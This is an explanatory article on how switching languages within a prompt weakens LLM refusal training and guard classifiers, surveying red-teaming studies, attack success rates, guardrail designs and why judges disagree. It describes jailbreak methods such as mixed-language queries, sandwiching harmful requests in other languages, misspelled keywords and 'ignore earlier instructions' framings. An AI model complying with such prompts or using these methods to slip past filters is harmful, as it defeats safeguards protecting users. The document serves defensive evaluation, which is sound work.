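# Language switching inside a prompt: how it evades safety classifiers and how to detect it

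## What code-switching is and where safety checks read a prompt

Code-switching means using two or more languages in one message. Bilingual people do it in speech and in writing, including when they write to chatbots. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests, and many put separate filters around them, but both protections tend to work best in English and a few other widely written languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists code-switching among the things that can weaken both. A prompt (the message a user sends to a model) that changes language partway through may therefore get an answer that the same request in English would not. Most mixed-language prompts, though, come from people who simply write that way.

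### Three forms

The language can change between sentences, within a sentence or within a single word. *I am borrowing ya mixing?* (Bali, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the first two with Hindi and English. In "I was going for a movie yesterday. raaste men mujhe Sudha mil gayi", the writer finishes an English sentence and then adds in Hindi that she met Sudha on the way. The same story in one sentence could be "Main kal movie dekhne jaa rahi thi and raaste me I met Sudha". A switch point is a place between two words where the language changes. This sentence has five, or three if "movie" now counts as a Hindi word.

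When a switch happens within a word, one language usually supplies the stem and the other the ending. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (Çetinoğlu, Schulz and Vu, 2016) gives the example *Aufgabeler*, "assignments", which combines the German *Aufgabe* with the Turkish plural *-ler*. The frequency of mixed words depends on the languages. Turkish builds words by adding endings, and mixed words make up 1.16% of a collection of Turkish-German tweets, compared with at most 0.04% of a Spanish-English collection.

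Some linguists use "code-switching" only for language changes between sentences and call changes within a sentence "code-mixing". Çetinoğlu and colleagues use "code-switching" for all three forms, which is the practical choice for safety work because a filter has to handle all of them.

### Borrowing, romanization and translation

*A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes code-switching from borrowing by grammar. Code-switching alternates between two grammatical systems, whereas a borrowed word has become part of the language that took it in. An English speaker who says "This is a good baile!" needs to know only one Spanish word, for a dance party. A child who says "Echte Name-si Christa" ("her real name is Christa"), with a Turkish possessive ending on a German noun, has to know which language's word order and endings to use. Even trained annotators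 disagree about whether some single words are borrowed or code-switched.

Bali and colleagues tried to distinguish borrowings from switches using word frequencies. They took 119 English words that Facebook users had put into Hindi sentences and looked up the frequency of each word (*fe*) and of its most common Hindi synonym (*fh*) in a Hindi newspaper corpus of 51 million words. Newspapers rarely code-switch, so an English word that is common there has probably become part of Hindi. They classed a word as a switch if log(*fh*/*fe*) was above a margin δ, a borrowing if it was below −δ, and ambiguous in between. With δ set to 1, this gave 69 switches, 11 borrowings and 39 ambiguous words. "Vote", "party" and "team" came out as ambiguous, although native speakers plainly treat them as Hindi, so the researchers also counted any ambiguous word with a frequency above 1,000 as borrowed. That still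 left 31 words ambiguous. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and conclude that there is no sharp boundary between borrowing and switching.

By the same test, "film" is a borrowing, so "Mera bhai film dekh raha hai" ("my brother is watching a film") is a plain Hindi sentence. A detector that treats every English-looking word as a switch will therefore flag a lot of ordinary Hindi.

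Romanization keeps the language but writes it in Latin letters instead of its usual script. It is very common online. Only about 3% of the Facebook posts that Bali and colleagues collected were wholly in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, yet more than a third of the single-language sentences in their annotated sample were Hindi. Most of that Hindi must therefore have been in Latin letters. Translating a whole prompt replaces one language with another, without mixing them.

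| Form | Sentence | Languages | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | My brother is reading a book. | English | Latin |
| Whole translation | मेरा भाई किताब पढ़ रहा है। | Hindi | Devanagari |
| Romanized translation | Mera bhai kitab padh raha hai. | Hindi | Latin |
| Code-switched, one script | My brother kitab padh raha hai. | English and Hindi | Latin |
| Code-switched, two scripts | My brother किताब पढ़ रहा है। | English and Hindi | Latin and Devanagari |

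To find out which change causes a failure, researchers have to make one change at a time. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) did this in *BanglaShield* with 10,245 Bangla prompts. They wrote each prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and with some of its words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. This is a paired test, in which the content stays the same and only the written form differs. Without a paired test, a finding that a filter is weak "in Hindi" could refer to any of the last four rows of the table.

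### How common it is

Most multilingual people code-switch, according to *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025). The measured figures are for messages rather than people, and they vary widely by place and medium.

*Estimating Code-Switching on Twitter with a Novel Generalized Word-Level Language Detection Technique* (Rijhwani, Sequiera and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest count of code-switching. Software labelled the language of every word in 50 million tweets, covering seven languages that use the Latin script, and about 3.5% of the tweets mixed languages. The share was 12% in Istanbul and 1% in Houston, where a third of the population speaks Spanish. Across 24 cities, mixed tweets were less common where more tweets were purely English (a correlation of −0.85). The 3.5% is a rough figure. On labelled test tweets, the software was wrong about whether a tweet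 was mixed 12% of the time, and it tended to detect languages that were not there, so the true share may be lower. The count also excludes languages written in other scripts.

Bali and colleagues found more code-switching between Hindi and English. They annotated about 1,060 posts from the Facebook pages of two film stars, a politician and the BBC's Hindi service. Of these, 17.2% had words of one language inside a sentence of the other, and at least 4.2% changed their main language partway through.

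People may mix languages less when they write to chatbots. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 university students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, each held two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. Many people on these islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu, in daily life. Of the 479 messages the students sent, 13 (2.7%) mixed languages. One student began a message in Papiamentu about wanting to become a teacher and ended it with Dutch terms for education policy and school inspection. The chatbot always opened in English and had instructions to reply in one language at a time, which probably reduced mixing, and 13 messages are few from which to estimate a rate. The students changed language *between* messages much more often. Depending on the topic and the model, 28% to 67% of them did so at least once in a conversation. A check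 that examines one message at a time will miss most of these changes.

None of these studies counted harmful messages, but linguists give everyday reasons for code-switching. Doğruöz and colleagues mention reasons such as showing group membership, quoting somebody, getting a listener's attention, and softening or strengthening a remark. If ordinary writers mix languages in a few percent of their messages, and in some communities in a sixth of them, there would have to be a huge number of attackers for them to account for more than a small part of all mixed-language messages.

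### One prompt through a deployed system

The prompt "Mere bhai ko kitaben pasand hain. Can you suggest one for his birthday?" starts with a Hindi sentence meaning "My brother likes books" and then switches to English. *Content Safety*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a typical arrangement with a check on the input before the main model and a check on the output after it.

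The input check uses a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. In NVIDIA's example, the software sends the guard a prompt that contains the user's message and the safety policy, for instance on hate speech and dangerous content, and asks whether the message violates the policy. A small program then determines the verdict by searching the guard's reply for words such as "yes" or "unsafe". If the verdict is unsafe, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user's prompt goes to the main model.

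Each guard covers only certain languages. One of NVIDIA's guard models supports nine, including Hindi and English, but that doesn't show whether it can handle Hindi in Latin letters or a mixture of Hindi and English. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that its filters "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". Coverage varies by filter and service tier. The content filter covers more than eighty combinations of language and script in the Standard tier and three languages in the Classic tier, while the word filter covers only English, French and Spanish. Hindi in Latin script is on the list for denied topics, which are subjects the customer has chosen to block, but not on the list for content filters. Every entry is a single language, so customers can't tell from the lists how well a filter handles a mixture of two supported languages. They would have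 to test that, and AWS recommends testing the languages they intend to use.

The birthday prompt now reaches the main model, whose safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Dan and colleagues report that the examples for this training come mainly from a few high-resource languages, those with plenty of text to learn from, and that the refusals carry over unevenly to other languages. They tend to carry over worst to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The model may therefore understand a harmful request written in a form it has seldom learned to refuse.

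The output check applies a guard model to the answer, which may be in a different language from the prompt. Bush and colleagues instructed their chatbots to reply in the language of the student's latest message, but in one exchange the chatbot replied in Spanish to a message in the local creole. An output filter therefore has to cover the languages the model can write, even those the users never type. However, if the model answers a mixed-language prompt entirely in English, the output check has an easier text to judge than the input check had.

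Any of these stages can use language identification (LID), which automatically labels text with the language or languages it is written in. Most identifiers give a whole text one label, which cannot describe a mixed-language message, so detecting a switch usually requires labelling each word.

NeMo Guardrails uses a language identifier to choose the language of its refusal message from nine options, with English as the fallback. The label doesn't affect the verdict, so if the identifier mistook a blocked Hindi-English prompt for English, the only harm would be that the user got the refusal in English. If a system instead uses the label to decide which filter or translator gets the prompt, a wrong label can change the verdict.

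A language identifier can help detect whether a message mixes languages, but whether the message is harmful is a separate question, which a guard model can help answer. The birthday prompt mixes languages but is harmless, and a dangerous request written entirely in English has no switch to detect.

### How tests keep score

Suppose that someone tests a system with 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts are invented.

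| Prompts | Guard flags | Guard passes | Harmful answer reaches the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 0 | 900 |

The 8 harmful answers come from the 20 harmful prompts that the guard let through. The main model refused the other 12, or the output check stopped the answer. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- *Attack success rate* is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer: 8 of 100, or 8%.
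- *Unsafe-as-safe rate* is the share of harmful prompts that the guard labels safe: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- *False positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the guard wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- *F1* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 71%.

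The attack success rate depends on which safety checks the testers turn on. If they send prompts straight to the main model, with no guard or output check, the rate measures only that model's safety training. The unsafe-as-safe rate, which is the share of unsafe prompts the guard labels safe, measures only the guard. The main model may still refuse a prompt that the guard lets through.

Some guards use more than two labels. Kabir and colleagues sort prompts into safe, offensive, harmful and severe, and they define the unsafe-as-safe rate as

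USR = (1/|U|) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = 0], with the sum over all prompts i in U,

where U is the set of prompts that are not safe, ŷᵢ is the label the classifier gives to prompt i, and 0 stands for "safe". The bracket counts as 1 when the classifier says "safe" and as 0 otherwise. A severe prompt that the classifier calls merely offensive does not raise this rate, though it is still a mistake. With several labels, researchers often quote *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, in which a rare label weighs as much as a common one.

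Tests of language identifiers also measure recall and false positives, but the positive cases are texts containing a given language, not harmful prompts. For Hindi, recall is the share of texts containing Hindi that the identifier labels as Hindi, and a false positive is a text with no Hindi that it labels as Hindi. An identifier with 95% recall on Hindi may help find mixed-language prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful ones a guard would catch.

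## Assessing the threat: how often mixed-language prompts get harmful answers

In most published tests, models give harmful answers more often to mixed-language prompts than to the same prompts in English, but the difference varies widely. In a 2025 test, three small open models gave harmful answers roughly two to seven times as often. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2026, gave almost no harmful answers with any language mixture, and a large test with African languages found no consistent rise over English. The result depends on the model, the prompts, the version of the prompts used for comparison and the software that classifies answers as harmful.

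These tests send prompts straight to a model, so a complete system with input and output checks should let through less.

### Early tests against English

Researchers have tested two general forms of mixed-language prompts. Some alternate languages within a sentence, as in ordinary code-switching. Others surround the harmful request with harmless sentences in other languages, as in the Sandwich Attack that Upadhayay and Behzadan described in 2024.

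Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested alternation within a sentence on ten models. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) They started from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with human translations into nine other languages, and produced 315 mixed queries containing 7.8 languages each on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored every response on whether it was harmful, whether it contained a refusal and whether the model had understood the query. For six of the models they print the attack success rates, in percent:

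| Model | English | Korean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43 | 16.57 | 29.52 |
| GPT-4o | 13.65 | 19.37 | 26.03 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 | 13.40 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.28 | 22.47 | 33.63 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.45 | 30.15 | 46.74 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.13 | 27.35 | 43.17 |
| Average of the six | 14.20 | 21.55 | 30.38 |

Yoo and colleagues summarise their result as 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, but that figure does not follow from the printed scores. On these six models, the average attack success rate roughly doubles, rising by 16.2 points, so "about double" is a safer summary. No single model's increase is close to 46.7%. The relative increases range from 91% for GPT-4o to 150% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest increase in points is 26.3. The four models without printed scores probably don't explain the gap. According to the paper, mixed queries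 were more successful than every other form on all models except Claude 3 Sonnet, and even if those four had shown no increase, the average relative increase over ten models would still be about 71%. The 46.7% figure may be a mix-up, since 46.74 appears in the results as Qwen 1.5's score on mixed queries.

Much of that doubling occurs without mixing. When Yoo and colleagues translated whole prompts into a single low-resource language, the same six models averaged 26.0%. Translation alone therefore accounts for about 12 of the 16 points, and mixing adds about four. The form with surrounding sentences averaged 28.0%, between the two. A filter that catches mixed-language prompts but not whole translations would miss most of the problem in these models.

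Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception, with a rate of 3.18% on mixed queries, above its English rate but far below its 13.40% for Korean. The two other Claude 3 models also had lower rates on mixed queries than on Korean ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect the rates are low because the models had already seen similar prompts, since MultiJail draws mainly on prompts that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had published and probably used in training. If so, the low rates would not carry over to new prompts.

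GPT-4o's responses contained a refusal phrase 99.2% of the time in English and 54.2% of the time on mixed queries, a drop of 45 points. Attack success rose by only 12 points, so most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful answers. Many became deflections, responses that neither refuse nor comply, usually because the model has misunderstood. For example, a model deflects when somebody asks "Mere bhai ko kitaben pasand hain. Can you suggest one for his birthday?" and it explains what the Hindi words mean. GPT-4o seemed to understand 89% of the English prompts and 67% of the mixed ones.

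Those figures may also reflect a problem with the scoring. If 99.2% of GPT-4o's English responses contained a refusal and 13.65% were harmful, then at least 12.8% were harmful despite containing a refusal. It would be surprising if nearly every harmful answer in English came with a refusal, even though a model can start by refusing and then help anyway, which Yoo and colleagues count as a successful attack.

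The queries are also unlike what bilingual people write, since nobody uses eight languages in one sentence. But Yoo and colleagues also tested mixtures of fewer languages on GPT-4o and Llama 3. They report that even two-language mixtures got more harmful answers than prompts in one language, though the full mixture of ten got the most.

*Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mixed languages in both the queries and the responses, drawing on 55 languages. It found that the models could follow these mixtures and that this ability weakened their safety training. A model has to interpret a harmful request before it can comply, so better language skills may increase the risk unless safety training improves too.

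### Small open models

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest increases. The study tested three small open models on ten languages, each mixed with English, which is closer to real code-switching than a sentence that combines ten languages. On prompts about widely recognised harms such as extremism and violence, switching from English to mixed-language prompts raised average attack success from 9% to 68% for phi-4B, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 18% to 72% for Mistral (7B). A second set of prompts covered local sensitivities, such as caste discrimination in India. The English versions of these prompts succeeded more often, and mixing languages raised the rates by less, from 75% to 84% for Llama, from 74% to 85% for Mistral and from 37% to 69% for phi.

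It would be unusual for such large increases to be pure measurement error, but the exact sizes deserve some doubt.

 

For the widely recognised harms, the English scores are all multiples of 1/74, as they would be with 74 prompts per language, but most of the mixed-language scores are not. The two sets of scores therefore don't seem to come from the same number of responses, which is a problem because only the form of the prompt should differ between them. GPT-4o was the only judge, and it was instructed to assess cultural respect and neutrality as well as safety, so some of the answers counted as harmful may have been offensive but not dangerous.

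### Newer models against English

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, ran a better-controlled comparison in October 2026. They took 190 harmful requests and wrote each in nine versions, one wholly in English and eight in which Chinese or Spanish replaced part of the English. In this paired test, the share of harmful answers was:

| Model | All English | Range over the eight mixed versions |
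|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% to 11.6% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 3.7% to 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% to 1.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% to 25.3% |

For three of the four models, every mixed version got more harmful answers than the English version. With 190 requests, the smallest of these increases could easily be chance. The largest is unlikely to be chance, because the 95% interval for Gemini's rate of harmful answers is 1.5% to 6.7% in English and 7.8% to 17.0% in its worst mixed version. Chinese and Spanish are both high-resource languages, so a system can't avoid the problem by supporting only widely written languages.

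GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in every version, so a model can keep refusing when the language changes. This result doesn't show that the model would refuse as often in other languages or with requests written to be harder to refuse.

The choice of requests limits these results. Zhou and colleagues began with 300 and dropped any that they could not divide cleanly or whose meaning an automatic check could not confirm in all nine versions. This left no copyright requests and only three about chemical or biological harm, so assessing the threat in those areas requires a different test.

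### African languages and the choice of baseline

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more models, with code-switching closer to everyday use. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 harmful prompts in English about local institutions and situations. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of these prompts and adapted the details to each country. Six languages (Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba) also have a version mixed with English, which a bilingual speaker corrected wherever it sounded unnatural. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and deflections.

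The paper compares the mixed prompts with prompts wholly in the African language. In the six models that its main text covers, deflection fell and average attack success fell too, by between 0.9 and 7.9 points. Those averages include isiXhosa, although the paper explains that the mixed set leaves that language out. Without isiXhosa, DeepSeek-3.2's small fall becomes a small rise. The averages over the other six languages, in percent, are:

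| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African language | Harmful: mixed | Deflected: English | Deflected: African language | Deflected: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 21.6 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 23.6 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 21.6 | 6.1 | 29.1 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
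| DeepSeek-3.2 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.1 |

Mixed-language prompts can get harmful answers less often than prompts in the African language but more often than prompts in English. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English, 25% in Hausa and 20% in a mixture of the two, mixing lowers attack success by five percentage points compared with Hausa and raises it by ten compared with English. The comparison with Hausa shows the effect of adding English words, but defenders usually need the comparison with English, because it shows whether mixing gets a prompt past safety training that works in English.

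The second comparison also shows no general rise on these prompts. Mixed prompts scored about one point higher than English ones against GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and between one and eight points lower against the other four models. Each English score has a margin of error of about three to five points, so only the drops for Grok-4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 look clear.

However, Akinode and colleagues' prompt selection probably raised the English scores. They used GPT-5.2 to discard English prompts that it refused easily, and translated the rest. The English wording of the remaining prompts was therefore already fairly good at avoiding refusals, but the translations and mixtures were not filtered this way. Results on 100 prompts from an existing English benchmark, which were not filtered this way either, fit this explanation. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of them in English and to an average of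 15.7% in the six African languages. For DeepSeek-3.2, the figures were 0% and 18.0%. These 100 prompts have no mixed-language version, so they can't show the effect of mixing. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject matter, and the filter may explain only part of the gap.

The paper's appendix gives mixed-prompt results for twelve models, eight of which are not in the table above. In eleven of the twelve, the mixed prompts changed average attack success by less than four percentage points compared with the African language alone. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate rose from 2.7% to 26.8% while its deflections fell from about 60% to 9%. In Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-3.5-27B, deflections rose by more than 20 points. An average over many models would hide a change like Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a test on the model in use is more informative than a general figure.

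A low attack success rate may not last if it depends on deflection. Between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, deflections on the Amharic prompts fell from 50% to 27%, and harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. The newer model apparently understood more of the prompts and complied with some of them. Harmless prompts were also deflected, which supports the idea that many deflections are misunderstandings. GPT-4o deflected 13% of harmless prompts in English and an average of 27% in the six African languages. But misunderstanding can't explain all deflections, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of harmful prompts in plain English, and the instructions to GPT-4.1 grouped incomplete and evasive answers together.

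### Two scripts of one language

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests romanization rather than code-switching, because its mixed prompts alternate lines in two scripts but stay in one language. Across twelve models and twelve South Asian languages, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time in the native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two. The lower rate for mixed scripts than for native script is therefore not evidence that mixing languages makes prompts safer.

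Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also count an attack as successful if the model complies, even when its answer is harmless. They used harmless tasks with text from Wikipedia and surrounded them with instructions of the kind that attackers use, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. The model had to reply in a fixed format with a decision to refuse, comply or abstain, and a reply that broke the format counted as an abstention. If romanized text makes a model more likely to break the format, its attack success rate falls although the model is no safer. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri removed the format, success rates were between 93% and 100% for every model.

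Changing only the script nearly halved the score, so romanized text is worth testing separately. The result does not justify less caution about romanized or mixed input.

### How reliable the judges are

All of these rates, except those from *IndicJR*, which uses fixed rules, depend on a language model to judge which responses are harmful. Yoo and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments against those of one human, who was also an author of the paper, on 120 responses to mixed-language queries. They report 90.4% agreement on harmfulness, compared with 61.0% for Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta.

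Akinode and colleagues did a much larger check and got a worse result. Three native speakers labelled each of 1,500 responses from five models. As the judge, GPT-4.1 matched the majority label 65.1% of the time, while random guessing among the three possible labels would match about a third of the time. Its agreement was 79.8% for Swahili but only 57.0% for Amharic, which has its own script. Newer judges did slightly better overall, with Gemini 3.5 at 69.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 68.2%. Amharic was also difficult for people, with all three annotators choosing different labels for 36 of its 250 responses, compared with 4 to 14 in each of the other languages.

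These were responses to prompts wholly in African languages, so the check doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 judges responses to mixed prompts. GPT-4.1 may do better on those if models tend to answer mixed prompts in English, as Yoo and colleagues observed with their queries. Zhou and colleagues tested their judge more directly, though only for English mixed with Chinese or Spanish. Two people labelled 185 responses, most of them to mixed prompts. The main judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed with the final human label on harmfulness in 178 cases, or 96%, but most of the responses were obviously harmless refusals, which made agreement easy. The judge marked 20 responses as harmful and the humans marked 15.

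The judge counted too many harmful answers in that check, but it may have counted too few in *TukaBench*. The native speakers found harmful content in 47% of GPT-4o's responses to a sample of only 50 prompts per language, while GPT-4.1 flagged 23.5% of its responses to the full set. The sampled prompts may have been harder than average, so the gap may not all be error. Even so, no simple correction would work for both tests.

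A judge that makes the same mistakes in every language distorts the measured rates of harmful answers but leaves comparisons between prompt forms mostly intact. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, switching judges raised Gemini's measured rate from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same responses. In their main test, switching judges changed the differences between the mixed versions they compared by at most 1.1 points.

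Judging mistakes that depend on the language are more dangerous. Suppose a model actually gives harmful answers to 20% of English prompts and 25% of mixed ones, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers in English and 40% of those in mixed language. The measured rates would be 18% and 15%, so mixing would appear to make the model safer. With agreement as low as in *TukaBench*, differences of one or two points between forms mean very little, even when averaged over thousands of responses.

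The remedy is to have bilingual speakers label a sample of responses for each form and to report deflections separately from refusals. Labeling need not be expensive. Akinode and colleagues paid 20 cents per label, or about $900 for 4,500 labels.

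## Finding out why a change of language weakens a safety check

There are four main explanations for why mixed-language prompts can get more harmful answers. Safety training may cover fewer languages than the model can use (a coverage gap). Unfamiliar words may reach the model in pieces, so it no longer processes a warning word as a unit (fragmentation). A mixed prompt may contain fewer or weaker versions of the cues that normally lead to a refusal (dilution). Or the model may understand less of the prompt (misunderstanding). Several explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, correcting a prompt's spelling before checking it would help with fragmentation but do little about a coverage gap.

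| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | More harmful answers in languages that are rare in safety training, including to whole translations | Equal rates in well-covered and poorly covered languages that the model understands equally well |
| Fragmentation | Misspelled English weakens refusals too | The model still represents the request as harmful after reading the pieces |
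| Dilution | Changing or adding neutral words weakens refusals, even if the warning words stay in English | Only the language of the warning words matters |
| Misunderstanding | Fewer refusals, fewer useful harmful answers and more deflections, with worse answers to harmless prompts | Harmful answers rise while understanding falls |

### A coverage gap in safety training

Yoo and colleagues also compared languages with more and less training text when they tested mixtures of fewer languages on GPT-4o and Llama 3. They used every possible set of two, four, six, eight or ten languages, which made 160,965 queries. For the sets of six, they scored each language 0 (English), 1 (high-resource), 2 (medium) or 3 (low-resource) and added up the scores. Harmful answers became more common as the total rose from 7 to 15.

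This fits a coverage gap, but the other explanations predict much the same result, because models also tend to understand low-resource languages worst and tokenizers tend to break up words in those languages more. Part of the rise may also come from dropping English from the set, since a set can score 7 only if it includes English and 15 only if it doesn't.

A coverage gap doesn't so easily explain why harmful answers rose with the number of languages. Each language occurs equally often across all sets of a given size, so larger sets don't have a higher proportion of low-resource languages on average. Either safety training covers mixtures even less well than the individual languages, or mixing languages itself makes harmful answers more likely.

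Leaving English out of a prompt may make harmful answers more likely, even when every language used is high-resource. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models on spoken prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The models gave harmful answers to 16.4% of harmful prompts in one language, 17.0% of those that mixed English with another language and 20.9% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Much of this increase could come from the absence of English rather than from mixing, because the single-language average includes English, which typically had the lowest rate. If the English prompts had drawn no harmful answers at all, the other four languages would have averaged 20.5%.

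Measurements inside open models give more direct evidence. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier work on English prompts found a direction in these activations that controls refusal. Removing it suppresses refusals, and adding it can make a model refuse a harmless request. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that this direction is much the same in other languages, but that in many of them the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated. The models seem to have one mechanism for refusing, but the signal that triggers it seems to be weaker outside English.

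In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for that signal in three small open models. They paired 385 harmful prompts with harmless twins and translated both into other languages, for 18 in all. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could tell the twins apart well in all but the lowest-resource languages (an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This included languages in which the models often failed to refuse. The activations apparently contained the information needed for a refusal, but the models did not use it, as one would expect if they had learned the language in general training but learned to refuse mostly in English.

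However, such a classifier can pick up differences that the model doesn't use. The measurements also come from text translated in full. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that code-switching works differently, by disrupting how the model identifies the language, but they did not measure this.

### Words in pieces

A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The tokenizer, the software that divides up the text, usually keeps a common English word whole and splits a rare one. Suppose a filter has learned to flag the word "design". *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) gives "dezain" as a respelling people use in informal messages. A tokenizer might split that into "dez" and "ain", although the split varies between tokenizers. Neither piece is the token the filter learned, so the filter has to recognize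 the word from the combination.

Romanized text raises the same problem because it has no fixed spelling. The Hindi word for "book" can be written "kitab" or "kitaab". But *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) points out that tokenizers often break words in non-Latin scripts into meaningless pieces, and that romanizing them can help a model understand. Fragmentation therefore doesn't imply that romanized text is always riskier than the original script.

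Ifebi and colleagues report very high failure rates for some romanized languages, but something seems wrong with this part of their data. Romanization should barely change text in a language that already uses Latin letters. Yet for one such language, Qwen 2.5 failed to refuse 90% of the plain translations and 0% of the romanized ones.

Aswal and Jaiswal tested fragmentation with 460 harmful prompts in three versions: English, a mixture of Hindi and English, and the same mixture with key words misspelled. Without any added jailbreak instructions, misspelling roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers compared with mixing alone in two of the four models. In the other two, it slightly lowered the rate and made the answers less relevant. They didn't include a misspelled version in plain English, so the test can't show what misspelling does without mixing.

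They conclude that the tokenizer is the root of the problem, but their own measurements inside Llama 3 (8B) suggest a different cause. For each layer, they trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless English prompts by their activations, then applied it to the misspelled mixed prompts. Accuracy was about 50% at the input, no better than guessing, rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and was back at about 50% from layer 24. The model had evidently combined the fragments of the misspelled words in its early layers, and its activations stopped resembling those for English prompts later.

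Aswal and Jaiswal then retrained only the layers after the 17th, so that a misspelled mixed-language prompt produced nearly the same activations and output as its English version. Harmful answers to a separate set of 521 prompts fell from 46% to 22%, although the retraining included no new examples of refusals. About half of the failures could therefore be fixed without changing the tokenizer. This looks more like a gap in the safety training, which lacks unusual spellings as well as languages.

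Fragmentation may have more effect on understanding. Amharic is the only language that Akinode and colleagues tested in a non-Latin script. GPT-4o deflected 44% of their locally written harmful prompts in Amharic and 15% in Hausa, which they put at a similar resource level. Harmful answers were less common in Amharic (18%) than in Hausa (26%). Akinode and colleagues suspect that tokenizers handle the Amharic script badly, but they did not test this.

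### Diluted cues

A simple filter for messages about reading might give two points each for "reading", "book" and "library" and flag any message with five points or more. "My brother is reading a book in the library" gets six points. "Mera bhai library mein book padh raha hai" means the same but gets only four, so it passes, even though two of the three cue words are still in English. Modern classifiers weigh each word in its context, so an unchanged cue may also count for less when the words around it are unfamiliar.

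Banerjee and colleagues tried to measure this with integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each word contributes to a model's output. It starts from a blank input, moves towards the real prompt in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. They then ranked the words in each prompt by this score and calculated how far a word had fallen:

ΔRI(*w*) = 1 / (rank of *w* in the English prompt) − 1 / (rank of *w* in the mixed prompt)

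A word that drops from first place to fourth gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while one that drops from tenth to twentieth gets only 0.05. The measure therefore mostly reflects what happens to the top few words.

Insulting and hostile words fell in rank when an English question got a harmless answer and its mixed-language version got a harmful one, but the ranks hardly changed when both versions got the same kind of answer. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success, from 9% to 68% for phi-4B, to the questions whose answers turned harmful.

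One of their examples, from Mistral, seems to support dilution over fragmentation. A word that appears in English in both versions scores 0.87 in the English prompt and 0.41 in the mixed one, and fragmentation can't explain the drop because the word itself did not change. But the two prompts may not be versions of the same question. In the text, 0.79 is the English score of "waste", but in the table it is the score of "deface", which has a quite different meaning.

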